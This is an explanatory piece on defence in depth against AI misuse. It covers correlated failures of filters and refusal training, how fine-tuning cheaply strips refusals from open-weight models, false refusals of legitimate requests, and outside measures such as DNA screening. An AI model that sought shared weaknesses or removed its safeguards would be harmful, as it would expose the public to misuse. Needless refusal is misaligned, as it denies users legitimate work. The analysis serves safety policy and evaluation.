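Every safeguard fails sometimes, so companies combine several, an approach called defence in depth. Harm then requires all of them to fail. Suppose a request must pass a filter on the question, the model's own refusal training and a filter on the answer, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful requests.

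The failures may not be independent, because all three layers might have been trained on similar examples, or might all check one message at a time and miss a plan spread over many. Suppose a share s of harmful requests gets past every layer because of such a shared weakness. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so it misses a share m = (0.1 − s) / (1 − s) of the remaining requests. If the layers fail independently on those, the combined miss rate is s + (1 − s) × m³.

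| Requests that exploit a shared weakness | Combined miss rate | Harmful requests let through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 107 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 501 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

Testing each layer separately would give a miss rate of 10 per cent in every row, so only a test of the whole system can show how the rows differ. Attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that the layers have in common, so the proportion of requests that exploit one is likely to grow once someone finds it.

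More layers also mean more wrong refusals. If each of the three layers wrongly stops 5 per cent of legitimate requests, independently of the others, together they stop about 14 per cent. A company that adds a layer should therefore measure both rates again for the whole system.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because access limits and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. A filter is usually a separate program, which users can leave out. Refusal training is part of the model, but further training can undo it cheaply. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, mentions a study that did this to several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

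In CyberDualEval, the three open-weight models together refused 15 of 3,870 requests. Ten of those refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting one of the models, and a user could avoid that filter by running the model elsewhere.

Filtering training data is the most promising of the safeguards that may persist in a published model, because the model never learned the dangerous material. Filtering doesn't help once a user supplies the missing documents, and the AI Security Institute considers it unclear how precisely it can remove harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Researchers have tried suppressing dangerous knowledge after training and making models resist further training, but Bengio and colleagues report that neither has been robust so far.

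Removing harmful versions of models from hosting websites deters casual users more than determined ones, who may already have a copy or find one on another site.

To decide well whether to publish a model, a developer needs to test what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It trained versions of them for harmful tasks and reported that these did not reach its high capability thresholds. Such a test is more informative than a refusal rate for a model that anyone can modify.

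### Measures outside the model

Safeguards outside the model, such as patching software and screening DNA orders, can work against any attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model or no AI at all. Neither requires AI companies to refuse questions from vaccine researchers or software maintainers, though screening may delay some legitimate orders.

They are also less likely to share a weakness with the model's own safeguards, because they examine different evidence. In the table row where 5 per cent of harmful requests get past all three layers, a fourth filter with the same weakness would reduce the number let through only from 501 to 500. An outside measure that independently stopped half of the resulting attacks would leave about 250, even though it would miss five times as many attacks as the filter when tested alone.

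This calculation assumes that the outside measure works. Bengio and colleagues listed many such measures, including order screening, customer checks, offline backups and vaccine stockpiles, but found little concrete evidence of how effective most of them are against threats involving AI. Many come from older fields and were designed for ordinary criminals and natural disasters.

Some patching efforts are encouraging. Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly found a flaw in 2025 in time to stop an attempt to exploit it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding work on automatically translating old programs into Rust. But neither shows that attacks have become rarer or that machines stay vulnerable for less time.

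DNA screening should be easier to test. A government could send many companies harmless test orders, some resembling sequences of concern, and count how many each company questions and how many ordinary orders it delays. Repeating the test every year would show whether screening keeps up with AI-designed sequences, and which companies a criminal would be most likely to choose.

Paying for these measures may be harder than testing them. Millions of people benefit when an outbreak is stopped or a program is patched, but the DNA company or software maintainer bears much of the cost. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect organisations to invest too little on their own, and mention subsidies, public purchasing and legal liability as ways for governments to change this.
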